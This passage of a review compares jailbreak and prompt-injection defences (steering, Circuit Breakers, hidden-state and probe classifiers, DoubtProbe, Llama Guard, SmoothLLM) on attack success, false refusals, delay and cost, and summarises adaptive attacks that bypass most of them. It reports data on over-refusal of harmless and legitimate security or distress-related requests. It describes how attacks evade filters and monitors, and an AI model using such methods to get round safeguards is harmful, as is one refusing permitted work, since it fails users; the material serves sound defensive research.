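The matrix $\Delta$ should map harmless hidden states to roughly zero and harmful ones to roughly $r$. Suppose harmless states vary only in their first number, while harmful ones also have a second number close to 1. $\Delta$ can then output $r$ multiplied by the second number, whatever the first number is. In a real model, Sheng and colleagues find the directions that harmless prompts leave unused, restrict $\Delta$ to those directions, and fit it to harmful prompts by least squares. A jailbreak whose hidden state has no component in the unused directions would get no push towards refusal. The method therefore depends on how well the harmless examples cover ordinary use and how much attacks differ from those examples.

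Steering can also weaken refusals by accident. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) steered six open models towards traits not explicitly about refusal, such as openness or flattery. Depending on the trait, attack success rose by up to 57 percentage points or fell by up to 50. Steering a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model towards "self-awareness" raised its compliance with plain harmful requests from 4% to 42%, and adding a simple jailbreak raised it to 80%.

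The traits' names were a poor guide to their effects, but the angle between each trait's vector and the refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation in effect under a prefix injection attack in five of the six models. When Li and colleagues removed the part of a vector along the refusal direction, the vector's effect on attack success shrank, so the overlap seems to be a cause and not just a correlate. A provider who steers a model for its tone would be wise to retest its refusals afterwards.

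### Circuit Breakers

Circuit Breakers changes the weights, so nothing has to watch or adjust the model once it is running. The training compares the hidden states of the original model, $h_{\text{old}}$, with those of the model under training, $h_{\text{new}}$, using two losses:

$$L_{\text{harmful}} = \max\big(0, \cos(h_{\text{old}}, h_{\text{new}})\big), \qquad L_{\text{harmless}} = \lVert h_{\text{old}} - h_{\text{new}} \rVert$$

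The loss on harmful text is zero once the new hidden state is at right angles to the old one or points further away. For harmless text, any difference between the two states adds to the loss. Training minimises a weighted sum of the two losses.

Refusal training teaches the model what to write when it recognises a harmful request. Circuit Breakers instead disrupts the hidden states the model would need to write a harmful answer, whatever the wording of the request. This could help against disguised requests, since the content of the answer may be much the same for each disguise. However, the training loss for harmful examples doesn't specify what should replace the old hidden state, which helps explain why the model may produce gibberish instead of a refusal.

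### Borrowing another model's hidden states

A developer can run an open-weight model alongside the hosted one and use it only for detection. The application passes the user's message through the open model and feeds the resulting hidden states to a small classifier. If the classifier predicts harm, the application doesn't send the message to the hosted model. Hidden State Guard, from 2024, works this way in the benchmark by Xu and colleagues. The open model doesn't have to generate any text, so it doesn't matter whether it would refuse the message.

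GradSafe, also from 2024, uses gradients. It pairs the message with a compliant reply such as "Sure" and calculates how each of the open model's weights would have to change to make that reply more likely. For harmful requests, the changes in certain groups of weights tend to point the same way, presumably because safety training has made compliance unlikely for similar reasons. Harmless requests don't show this pattern. The score is the average similarity to a reference,

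$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos\big(g_k(x), \bar g_k\big)$$

where $g_k(x)$ is the gradient for message $x$ in the $k$th group of weights and $\bar g_k$ is the average for a few known harmful requests. GradSafe can work with a handful of examples and no further training, but calculating gradients takes more time and memory than running the open model forwards. It also needs an open model with safety training, since that is what produces the pattern.

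Both methods need full access to the open model but only the text sent to the hosted one, so they are black-box defences for the hosted model. Xu and colleagues classify Hidden State Guard this way. Both methods are also more like ordinary guard models than their names suggest. Llama Guard is an open model that classifies text by multiplying its last hidden state by a matrix to score the words "safe" and "unsafe". Hidden State Guard uses a different classifier for that final step.

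### When can an open model stand in for the hosted one?

There is little direct evidence on how well one model's hidden states predict another's replies. Hidden states borrowed from an open model reflect only how that model processes a request, so they can indicate that the request is harmful but not whether the hosted model would have refused it. This may be enough for a filter, since blocking a harmful request that the hosted model would have refused anyway does little damage.

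Predicting the hosted model's behaviour is much harder. Xu and colleagues wrote jailbreaks against four models and tried them on three others. CipherChat, a cipher-based attack, kept only 14% of its original success rate, and LLM-Adaptive, which searches for a prompt that makes a compliant opening likely, kept 46%. PAIR did better on the three others than on the original four, probably because some of the three had weaker safeguards. CipherChat's success rate on the models it attacked directly ranged from 0.5% on OpenAI's o1-mini to 68% on Mistral-7B. A developer who tested an attack on an open model would therefore have learned little about whether it would work on the hosted model.

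Detection should carry over better, as long as the open model can understand the message. A far more capable hosted model may understand a rare language, a cipher or a long chain of hints that a small open model can't, and then the small model's hidden states may contain no sign of the harm. The open model also needs the same context as the hosted model. If the developer passes it only the latest message, it can't detect a request spread over ten messages.

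The developer can also pass the hosted model's answer through the open model, which adds the same kind of delay as any other reply filter. As with guard models, attackers can practise their attacks on the open model if they find out which one the developer uses.

### Thirteen attacks and five defences

Xu and colleagues tested Hidden State Guard against 13 attacks on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They compared it with a self-reminder, Llama Guard, Circuit Breakers and Aligner, a separate model that rewrites answers. The table gives defence success rates for three of the attacks and the unweighted average over all 13. ActorBreaker spreads a request over several turns, and Multijail translates it into other languages.

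| Attack and protected model | Self-reminder | Llama Guard | Hidden State Guard | Aligner | Circuit Breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR, Mistral | 15% | 25% | 96% | 12% | 47% |
| PAIR, Llama | 78% | 0% | 97% | 15% | 76% |
| ActorBreaker, Mistral | 15% | 21% | 32% | 65% | 63% |
| ActorBreaker, Llama | 62% | 52% | 46% | 2% | 24% |
| Multijail, Mistral | 78% | 87% | 20% | 34% | 86% |
| Multijail, Llama | 95% | 72% | 49% | 51% | 78% |
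| Average of 13, Mistral | 31% | 69% | 88% | 45% | 71% |
| Average of 13, Llama | 91% | 58% | 92% | 39% | 77% |

Hidden State Guard did better than Circuit Breakers against 11 of the 13 attacks on each model. With Circuit Breakers as the white-box method, Hidden State Guard's recovered share against PAIR is about 2.1 on Mistral and 1.3 on Llama. The share can exceed 1 because Circuit Breakers doesn't set an upper limit on what internal access can achieve.

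The average results also depend heavily on the protected model. On Mistral, Hidden State Guard removed 88% of attack successes and the self-reminder removed 31%. On Llama, whose safety training makes reminders work better, the figures were almost equal, at 92% and 91%. On such a model, a developer gains little on average by borrowing hidden states, though the gain against a particular attack can still be large.

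Hidden State Guard's failures fit the conditions above. The self-reminder beat it on Multijail prompts on both models, possibly because a seven-billion-parameter model is too weak in Multijail's languages to represent the harm. The self-reminder also did better against ActorBreaker on Llama, possibly because the attack's individual messages can look harmless. Both explanations are after the fact, and the benchmark didn't test them.

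The near-perfect score against the other attacks is harder to interpret. When Xu and colleagues plotted hidden states from an early layer, successful jailbreaks formed a separate cluster for each attack method. A classifier that had seen examples of those methods could therefore score well by recognising their style. Hidden State Guard caused little or no loss of accuracy on the benchmark's tests for side effects, which covered arithmetic, logic and American football. None of those tasks looks dangerous, so the result gives almost no information about false refusals on, say, a chemistry homework site.

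Hidden State Guard was also slower than the simpler defences:

| Defence | Extra tokens | Extra memory | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | 0 | 0 | 0.2 s |
| Self-reminder | 87 | 0 | 1.4 s |
| Llama Guard | 636 | 15.3 GB | 0.8 s |
| Hidden State Guard | 298 | 5.9 GB | 3.2 s |
| Aligner | 2,279 | 5.9 GB | 29.7 s |

The largest limitation is the choice of protected models. Mistral-7B dates from 2023 and Llama-3-8B from 2024, and the open model behind Hidden State Guard was about as large as either, so it could probably interpret most of the inputs they could. The gap in ability would be much wider between a small open model and GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, and this benchmark can't show how much of the 88% or 92% would remain if a developer used one to protect the other.

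### Anthropic's production system

Anthropic protects its models with guard models called constitutional classifiers. It trains them on artificial conversations based on a constitution, a written set of rules about which content to allow. The versions in *Constitutional Classifiers++* concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic paid outside testers to look for universal jailbreaks, single methods that work on most questions in an area. In the table, a jailbreak is serious if it got useful answers to more than five of eight target questions, each with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answer.

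| System | Compute, relative to the oldest | Serious jailbreaks per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks of request and reply | 100% | 0.0187 (13 found) | 0.073% |
| Reply checked together with the request | 150% | 0.0089 (2 found) | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.0088 (5 found) | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5% | 0.0051 (1 found) | 0.050% |

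The first improvement in the table didn't use hidden states. Attackers had been getting the model to answer in coded language that looked harmless when read without the request. Anthropic then gave the classifier both sides of the conversation, and the rate of serious jailbreaks roughly halved. A developer can do the same with any guard model that accepts a request and a reply together.

Only the last row uses hidden states, and their clearest benefit there is lower compute. In the two-stage text system, the small classifier read everything and accounted for about 77% of the compute. Replacing it with a probe, which needs almost no compute, would cut the total from 27.8% to about 6.4%. The probe also passed only 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, down from about 10%, which accounts for the remaining drop to 3.5%.

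The evidence that the probe stopped more jailbreaks is weaker. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the previous system's rate, they would have found 1.7 serious jailbreaks on average, with about a 48% chance of finding one or none. The two systems also protected different models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The final system refused about one in 2,000 ordinary requests, more than the previous system but fewer than the oldest.

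### Separating access from data and scale

A provider's safeguards can beat a developer's because the provider can read the hidden states, but also because it has better training examples or can afford a larger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues partly separate these causes in a test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers. They trained two text classifiers and a probe that reads Claude Sonnet 4's hidden states, using similar data for all three, and set each to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations.

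The probe did better than the smaller text classifier and almost as well as the larger one, built from Claude Haiku 4.5. So with similar training data, a probe on hidden states was no more accurate than a good text classifier, but it needed far less compute. It also flagged more of the harmless scientific requests. The probe was trained on labels from an even larger text classifier, although Cunningham and colleagues report similar results with the original labels.

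Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone, and better than combining the two text classifiers. The text classifiers' scores on jailbreak attempts agreed more closely with each other than with the probe's, so the probe was less likely to make the same mistakes as either of them. This is the best evidence in the study that hidden states add information as well as saving money. A developer may get part of this benefit by combining a text filter with a probe on an open model, but a probe on a different model might make different mistakes, and nobody seems to have tested that combination on a current hosted model.

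The work on Gemini provides a closer comparison, because Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash in two ways. They prompted it to classify the text, as a developer could, and they also trained probes on its hidden states:

| Test | Flash classifying the text | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding requests flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% |
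| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 8.7% | 2.4% |
| Attacks over several turns missed | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 20.7% | 42.5% |
| Overall weighted error | 2.04% | 2.64% |

The overall error gives most weight to false alarms on everyday requests. On that measure, a language model reading the text did slightly better than every probe in the paper, even though the authors write that one probe beat all the language models. The probe was better on known jailbreaks and on harmless questions about security, but it missed about twice as many attacks that were spread over several turns or written as a story. Its main advantage was again its cost, which was more than 10,000 times lower. Using the probe for clear cases and sending the uncertain 8% to Flash gave a lower error than either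 alone, although the error bars were wide.

Other changes mattered more than the choice between text and hidden states. Moving from the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to Flash cut the text classifier's error from 3.71% to 2.04%, and a better probe design cut the probes' error from 6.18% to 2.64%. Adding long prompts to one probe's training data reduced its misses on long attacks from 88% to about 1%, but made training 22 times as expensive. A developer can pay for a larger text classifier and collect better examples without access to the hosted model's internals. But they can't get a 10,000-fold saving, because they must pay to run a second model for each check.

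The rules a classifier enforces also strongly affect false refusals. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes new classifiers for broad topics, including cybersecurity and biology. When they detect one of these topics, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5. Anthropic judged the cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, writes as though this fallback happens about 5% of the time. That would be a hundred times the refusal rate in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, but the two figures measure different things, since the older system screened for requests for help with weapons and a user who triggers the fallback still gets an answer.

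Anthropic later narrowed the biology rules. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company started with a very broad classifier so that it could release the model sooner, then rewrote the constitution with outside experts to exempt harmless uses in detail. In the September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic reported fewer false alarms from the cybersecurity classifiers than Fable 5 had at launch, though they still triggered more often than on Opus 5. It had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. A developer can rewrite the rules of a guard model in the same way if it accepts custom categories. For example, a homework site could list the chemistry in its syllabus and tell the guard model to allow it.

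## What do these defences cost harmless users and the developer?

Defences can refuse harmless requests, slow down replies and raise running costs. These drawbacks are hard to compare across the papers discussed so far, because those papers used different models and harmless questions. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven versions of nine earlier defences, along with a new defence of its own, on a single model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

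The 3,672 harmful prompts were 100 plain requests, 582 published jailbreaks, 390 role-play prompts from the DAN family, and 2,600 CodeAttack prompts. The harmless prompts were 805 everyday instructions from AlpacaEval and 775 questions made to look suspicious using the method behind the OR-Bench test.

GPT-4o judged whether replies to the attacks were harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged whether replies to harmless prompts withheld useful help, so a cautious but helpful answer didn't count as a refusal. Agreement with the majority of three human experts was 0.983 for GPT-4o and 0.896 for Claude. If these figures are the fraction of verdicts that matched, Claude disagreed with the experts on about one reply in ten, which is a lot compared with the study's false refusal rates, most of which are below 6%.

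### How DoubtProbe works

Many jailbreaks scatter or disguise a harmful request but leave enough for the model to piece it together. DoubtProbe is based on the idea that a short summary of such a prompt will tend to lose the hidden part. It works like this:

1. The application sends the user's message to the hosted model and to the defence at the same time, and holds back the reply.
2. One model call turns the message into a structured record. This lists the type of task, the user's goal, a short preview of each block of text or code, and any steps for decoding or assembling content.
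3. A second call rebuilds the request from the record alone.
4. A third call compares the original with the rebuilt version and blocks the message if important detail is missing. Its instructions are to ignore whether the request is safe.
5. A fourth call audits the original for harmful intent.
6. If either check blocks the message, the user gets a refusal. Otherwise, the application releases the reply.

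Yin and colleagues support the comparison step with a short proof. Let $f(Q)$ be the record of request $Q$. If two different requests have the same record, $f(Q_1) = f(Q_2)$, then no method that uses only the record can reliably rebuild both. The proof is correct, but it applies equally to harmless requests. In one CodeAttack example, the rebuilt version described three blocks of code only in general terms, so the comparison blocked the prompt. A pupil who pastes in a long program and asks for help finishing it might be blocked for the same reason. Neither harmless set was designed to test pasted code or long documents, so the measured false refusal rate may not reflect this problem.

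The audit is also less independent than the main description suggests. In the published prompts, it receives the rebuilt request too, so it can't start until the first two calls have finished.

The two checks catch different attacks. Removing the audit raised PAIR's success rate from 4.9% to 34.2%, and removing the comparison raised CodeAttack's from 0.1% to 8.7%. The comparison alone refused 1.6% of harmless requests and the audit alone 1.3%. Together they refused 1.9%, less than the sum, so they probably wrongly refused some of the same requests.

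### The trade-off on one model

Attack success in this table is the unweighted average over nine sets of attacks. Added delay is relative to the model with no defence.

| Defence | Attack success | False refusals, AlpacaEval | False refusals, OR-Bench | False refusals, average | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% | – |
| Refusal examples | 20.1% | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 16% |
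| Self-reminder, original | 11.4% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 2.8% | 22% |
| Self-reminder, optimised | 9.7% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.1% | 22% |
| SelfDefend, intent prompt | 8.7% | 5.3% | 1.7% | 3.5% | 7% |
| Goal prioritisation | 6.0% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 5.4% | 18% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 2.6% | 71.3% | 46.8% | 59.1% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.0% | 83.4% | 78.3% | 80.9% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.8% | 10.3% | 0.4% | 5.3% | 50% |
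| SmoothLLM | 0.4% | 95.0% | 97.8% | 96.4% | 1,307% |
| DoubtProbe | 3.3% | 2.2% | 1.6% | 1.9% | 5% |

DoubtProbe had lower rates of attack success and false refusal than both goal prioritisation and SelfDefend. The choice between DoubtProbe and the optimised self-reminder is closer. If one request in 1,000 is an attack, then at the average rates DoubtProbe would refuse about 125 more harmless requests than the reminder for each additional harmful answer it prevented. At the AlpacaEval rates, that number falls to about 16, because the two defences differ by about one prompt on that set.

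The OR-Bench figures are probably too low. Several defences refused fewer of these suspicious-looking questions than of the everyday instructions, although the set is designed to draw more refusals. Yin and colleagues generated their own 775 questions, which may have been easier than the published ones. SelfDefend's direct prompt wrongly blocked 2.1% of them, compared with 22.1% of 1,000 published OR-Bench questions in *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails*.

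Most of DoubtProbe's remaining attack success comes from the DAN prompts, which succeeded 24.9% of the time, down from 42.8% with no defence. Role-play prompts are written in fluent prose that survives being summarised and rebuilt, so the comparison detects little. However, the DAN failure that Yin and colleagues describe in detail is a question about targeting undecided voters with AI-generated political messages, without any role-play. Many people would consider that question legitimate, so the 24.9% may partly reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful.

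Yin and colleagues also ran three automated attacks that could revise their prompts after each response from the defended system. On 100 harmful goals, LLM-Fuzzer succeeded 4% of the time, PAIR 10% and AutoDAN-GA 22%. Yin and colleagues don't report how often these attacks succeeded with no defence, so DoubtProbe's effect on them can't be calculated. The PAIR figure also depends on a lowered threshold. PAIR normally counts only a score of 10 out of 10 as a success, but no attempt reached that, so they also counted scores of 9 after reading some of the replies. None of the three attacks was designed around DoubtProbe's comparison step. The tests covered only text typed by a user, not images, retrieved documents or models that use tools.

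### Why SmoothLLM and Llama Guard look so bad

A defence that refuses 96.4% of harmless requests is useless, but Robey and colleagues, who invented SmoothLLM, reported that it reduced performance only modestly. They measured accuracy on ordinary tasks instead of refusals, and Llama-2 lost about six percentage points on one of them. Its accuracy would have fallen much further if it had refused nearly everything.

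*Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) provides a more direct comparison. It tested SmoothLLM with ten copies and 10% of the characters changed, and counted false alarms on AlpacaEval, using refusal phrases as the judge. The range for each model covers three ways of changing the characters:

| Protected model | Harmless AlpacaEval prompts flagged |
|---|---|
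| Llama 2 | 31% to 58% |
| Vicuna | 8% to 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 4% to 7% |
| GPT-4 | 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | about 1% |

The protected model clearly makes a large difference, but Qwen2.5-72B is much more capable than Llama 2, so it should cope better with misspelled questions. The more likely explanation is that Yin and colleagues altered the messages too heavily. They don't state how many copies they used or how many characters they changed. Robey and colleagues found that heavily altered prompts often got a reply that the question was a series of unrelated words. The judges in the DoubtProbe study would count such a reply as safe after an attack and as a refusal after a harmless question, which would produce the pattern in the table.

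*SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails* reports that, on Llama-3-8B, SmoothLLM raised average attack success from 23.7% to 30.3%, and no defence wrongly blocked more than 22.1% of the OR-Bench questions.

Robey and colleagues suggest a variant that uses the altered copies only for the vote and then answers the original message, which preserved the model's ability to follow instructions. But the rule as printed withholds the original answer only if every altered copy produces a harmful reply, so a jailbreak that fails on most copies would still get its harmful answer. A developer would need to correct the rule before using it.

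Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* model card reports false alarm rates of 5.7% on requests and 4.0% on replies in an internal English test. In Wang and colleagues' SelfDefend tests, Llama Guard 3's rate on ordinary requests was only 1.4%. Meta warns that results depend on how well a test matches the model's policy, which includes a category for specialised financial, medical and legal advice. A mismatch in that category could explain some refusals of everyday questions, but probably not a refusal rate of 83%.

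The attack results make a set-up error more likely. Random-search attacks still succeeded 36% of the time with Llama Guard 3 in place, so the filter must have let through at least that share. It apparently blocked everyday instructions more often than these jailbreaks, which no reasonable safety policy would call for. Yin and colleagues ran the Llama Guard models through OpenRouter, an outside service, and the error could be in the prompt format or in how their software read the verdicts. Reš and colleagues got a similarly implausible result with Llama Guard.

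Llama Guard 4's 10.3% on AlpacaEval looks normal, since it is close to the 11% that NVIDIA's page for the model gives for Meta's own English test of replies. Llama Guard 3's rate on that test was three points higher, at about 14%, but its own model card gives 4.0%. Even a guard model's developer can get very different rates from different test sets.

### Who gets refused

Other tests confirm that a low false refusal rate on one model or set of questions doesn't carry over to another. In *Single-pass Detection*, self-examination flagged 35% of AlpacaEval prompts on GPT-4o-mini, 8% on GPT-3.5 and 2% on GPT-4. Phute and colleagues had found no false alarms on GPT-3.5. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested a diffusion language model with a self-reminder and with RPO's optimised suffix. With either defence, the model refused fewer than 1% of ordinary reasoning, mathematics and coding tasks. But on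 XSTest's harmless but alarming questions, the reminder raised refusals from 12.2% to 20.6%, and RPO raised them to 28.3%.

People who work on sensitive subjects will probably meet more of these refusals. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) studied refusals of legitimate security work using data from an officially sanctioned cyber defence competition. It notes that many safety benchmarks count every refusal as a good result, so they can't show when a model turns away a defender. A developer at a security company could give a guard model finer rules. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests weighing how much the answer would contribute to an attack, how much harm could follow, how technically complex the request is, how much the answer would help defenders, and how often legitimate users make such requests.

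Llama Guard poses a more basic problem for a health application, because its standard hazard categories include specialised medical advice. The developer would need to remove that category or risk blocking the conversations the application is mainly meant to support.

A refusal can also do harm. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) notes that people who mention suicidal thoughts are usually expressing distress, not asking for help to hurt themselves. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026) warns that refusing them can add to their distress or make it harder to find care. If a pupil on the homework site writes something like this, a self-harm filter may correctly flag the message, but a stock refusal is a poor response. The developer should answer such messages with a separate, supportive reply.

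*How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) points out that a defence with good average results may still accept one harmless question and refuse a near-identical one. The user can often get round this by rephrasing, but has no way of knowing that the wording caused the refusal.

### Delay and extra calls

DoubtProbe adds little delay because its checks run while the hosted model writes its answer. If $T_M$ is the time the answer takes and $T_1$ to $T_4$ are the times for the four checking calls, the user waits about

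$$\max\big(T_M,\; T_1 + T_2 + \max(T_3, T_4)\big)$$

Suppose the checks take 8 seconds in total. A 20-second answer finishes no later than before, but an application that used to stream its replies now shows nothing for the first 8 seconds. A 2-second answer now takes 8 seconds, four times as long as before.

The measured 5% is therefore specific to the length of the answers in the test, which used only five harmless and five harmful prompts, with three timed runs of each. The test also ran one prompt at a time, so the checks never competed with other users for the server. The timings are rough, since the self-reminder came out at 22% even though it adds only a short passage to the prompt and no extra calls. SmoothLLM's delay is large enough to be convincing. Its replies took 14 times as long as normal, which is about what one would expect from processing 14 copies one after another, and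 a developer could shorten the wait by sending them in parallel.

Guard models vary widely in speed. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports 0.86 seconds for an undefended Llama-3-8B, 0.7 to 0.8 seconds for Llama Guard's check, and about 12 to 13 seconds for GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Speed does not reliably indicate quality, though. QGuard, another filter, took 3.9 seconds and stopped every attack but refused nearly all harmless prompts.

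Running DoubtProbe's calls in parallel saves time but not money, because each request still takes five calls instead of one. When DoubtProbe blocks a message, the developer may also have already paid for part of an answer that the user won't see.

### Upkeep and stacked defences

A defence that works well on one model may need retesting after an upgrade. When Yin and colleagues switched from Qwen2.5-72B to Llama-3.1-70B without changing DoubtProbe's prompts, false refusals rose from 1.9% to 4.6%. Without the defence, the rate rose only from 0.1% to 0.2%, so nearly all of the increase came from the defence.

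Detecting such a change takes a fairly large test. A developer needs about 1,100 harmless requests before the change and another 1,100 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4% at the usual 5% significance level. With DoubtProbe, each set of 1,100 requests takes about 5,500 model calls, plus the work of judging the replies. The developer also has to repeat the attack tests, which some providers' terms may restrict.

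Adding defences doesn't always add much protection. In *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails*, GuardReasoner let through 14.1% of attacks when it checked replies and 28.0% when it checked requests. But the final attack success rates were almost the same, at 14.1% and 13.5%, probably because the model itself refused many of the attacks that the request filter missed.

*How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (2025) distinguishes greater caution from better detection, much as Gupta and Tanwisuth do. It found that some combinations of defences increase safety, while others give a better balance between safety and helpfulness. Combining two defences that both make the model more cautious is likely to increase false refusals. Defences can also undo each other. A paraphraser would probably remove the punctuation that AlcaTRAz inserts, and a defence that randomly changes characters would damage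 a safety reminder if the application had already added it to the message.

### One month on the homework site

Suppose the homework site handles 300,000 questions a month with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each call sends 500 tokens, including a 200-token question, and gets a 400-token answer. Anthropic lists stored input for this model at $0.10 per million tokens, a twentieth of the normal price, so ordinary input costs $2 per million. The example assumes output costs five times as much as input, as it did on Claude Fable 5.1. Cloudflare lists the guard model *llama-guard-3-8b* at $0.484 per million input tokens.

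The token counts for the self-reminder and Llama Guard come from the earlier benchmark of five defences. Those for DoubtProbe are estimates based on the length of its published prompts.

| Defence | Extra tokens per question | Monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $1,500 |
| Self-reminder | 87 input | $1,552 |
| Llama Guard 3 on requests | 636 input | $1,592 |
| DoubtProbe, all calls on Sonnet 5.5 | 2,150 input, 510 output | $4,320 |
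| SmoothLLM with ten copies | 4,500 input, 3,600 output | $15,000 |

DoubtProbe nearly triples the bill, even though it added only 5% to the delay in its own test. The developer could run its four checks on a cheaper model, but would then have to remeasure the false refusal rate. On Claude Opus 5.5, where input costs $4 per million tokens, every cost in the table would double except Llama Guard's $92.

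False refusals also cost money. If every question were harmless and DoubtProbe refused 2.2% of them, as it did on AlpacaEval, the site would refuse about 6,600 questions a month, compared with 300 with no defence. If one in ten of the extra refusals led to a support message that cost $2 to answer, the developer would pay another $1,260 a month.

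## Do the gains hold against attackers who adapt?

Most of the defences described so far have been tested, usually by their own inventors, against either a fixed list of attacks or a general-purpose attack such as PAIR. A determined attacker can study how a defence works, design an attack to suit it, and keep trying until something gets through. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations tested twelve published defences this way in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). Their attacks got past most of the defences in more than 90% of test cases, although most of the inventors had reported attack success rates near zero.

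### Four kinds of attacker

Nasr and colleagues describe all their attacks as versions of one loop:

1. Propose some candidate attacks.
2. Score each one by how the defended system responds.
3. Select the most promising.
4. Update the way of proposing new ones, and start again.

PAIR and GCG also fit this description, but Nasr and colleagues tuned the loop to each defence and used much more computation.

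The evaluation used four kinds of attacker. The first was GCG, a gradient-based attack that needs the model's weights. The second was a language model without safety training, which improved through reinforcement learning as it interacted with the defended system. The third was a search program that kept a pool of earlier attempts and had another language model write variations on them, with up to 800 queries per test case. The fourth was a public competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

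Nasr and colleagues picked the attackers they expected to do best against each defence. The results therefore can't be used to rank the defences, but the setup is realistic because a real attacker also chooses an attack after the developer has chosen a defence. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* notes that no defence was best overall in two earlier benchmarks, one with 19 attacks and one with nine, so an attacker can usually switch to a better attack. Nasr and colleagues also checked the successful attacks by hand, which removes much of the usual doubt about automated judges.

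Only two of the twelve tests, those of RPO and Circuit Breakers, involved jailbreaks. The other ten involved prompt injection, a different problem with its own success rates.

### The two jailbreak defences

RPO is a defensive suffix that a program finds by searching against known attacks. On HarmBench, the reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded against it 98% of the time and the gradient-based attacker 96%. Circuit Breakers, which retrains the model's weights, did no better against the reinforcement-learning attacker, which succeeded every time.

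Nasr and colleagues don't give the success rates of these attacks on the same models without a defence, but the attacks succeed so often that this hardly matters. If an attack succeeds 98% of the time with RPO in place, RPO can have added at most two percentage points to the refusal rate. For Circuit Breakers, the refusal rate $w$ in the recovered-share formula was zero, so $w - n$ can't be positive, and there is no white-box gain against this attacker for a black-box defence to recover.

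Access to a model's internals is therefore not enough to make a defence robust. JBShield, for example, reads hidden states to detect two signals, one for toxic content and one for a jailbreak, and its inventors reported that no adaptive attack succeeded. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) found that ordinary GCG also failed to evade it, but broke the defence with a new attack that targets the detector's two signals as well as the model's tendency to refuse.

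All of these attackers had information that the user of a hosted model lacks. GCG needs gradients, and the attack on JBShield uses hidden states. The reinforcement-learning attacker's score depended partly on how likely the model was to produce a given harmful text, which requires token probabilities. This attacker also received the methods section of the paper describing each defence. The 98% therefore doesn't estimate how often RPO's suffix would fail on a hosted model that returns only text.

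The extra information may not have been essential, though. Nasr and colleagues print a successful attack on RPO that disguises the request as fiction, a familiar technique that people often use without special access. They also saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with prompting defences and those that worked without them. Lack of access probably matters more for attacks on a provider's probe, because an attacker can't calculate gradients through a model whose weights are secret.

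### Ten tests on prompt injection

In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that a model will read while working for somebody else. If the homework site let its assistant read web pages and send email, a stranger could attack a pupil by planting instructions on a page for the assistant to send the stranger that pupil's essay.

Most of the tests used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace in which a model handles messages, files and travel bookings. An attack succeeds if the model carries out an instruction planted by the attacker. Refusal training offers little help because an action such as sending an email is harmless in itself, so the model has to work out whose instruction it is following. The attack success rates below therefore can't be compared with jailbreak rates, but the defences are of familiar types.

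Spotlighting marks some of the text with special delimiters so that the model can tell trusted text from untrusted. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. PromptGuard, Model Armor, Protect AI's detector and PIGuard are filters. MELON runs the model a second time with a different task and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions both times. The table gives results for the search program on 80 test cases. "Tries" is the median number of queries before the first success, leaving out cases the program never broke.

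| Defence | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Tries | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Tries | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 75% | 58 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 47% | 73.5 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 69% | 38 | 73% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 75% | 45 | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 56% | 76 | 59% |
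| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 81% | 81 | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 49% | 82 | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 71% | 110 | 58% |

Nasr and colleagues point out that fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, while their search succeeded at least 95% of the time on three of the four models they tested. The contrast is real, but the 1% is a little misleading because it comes from Spotlighting on a model whose makers had already trained it to resist prompt injection. With no added defence, the fixed attack succeeded only 5% of the time on that model. On Gemini, Spotlighting lowered the fixed attack's success rate by only two percentage points.

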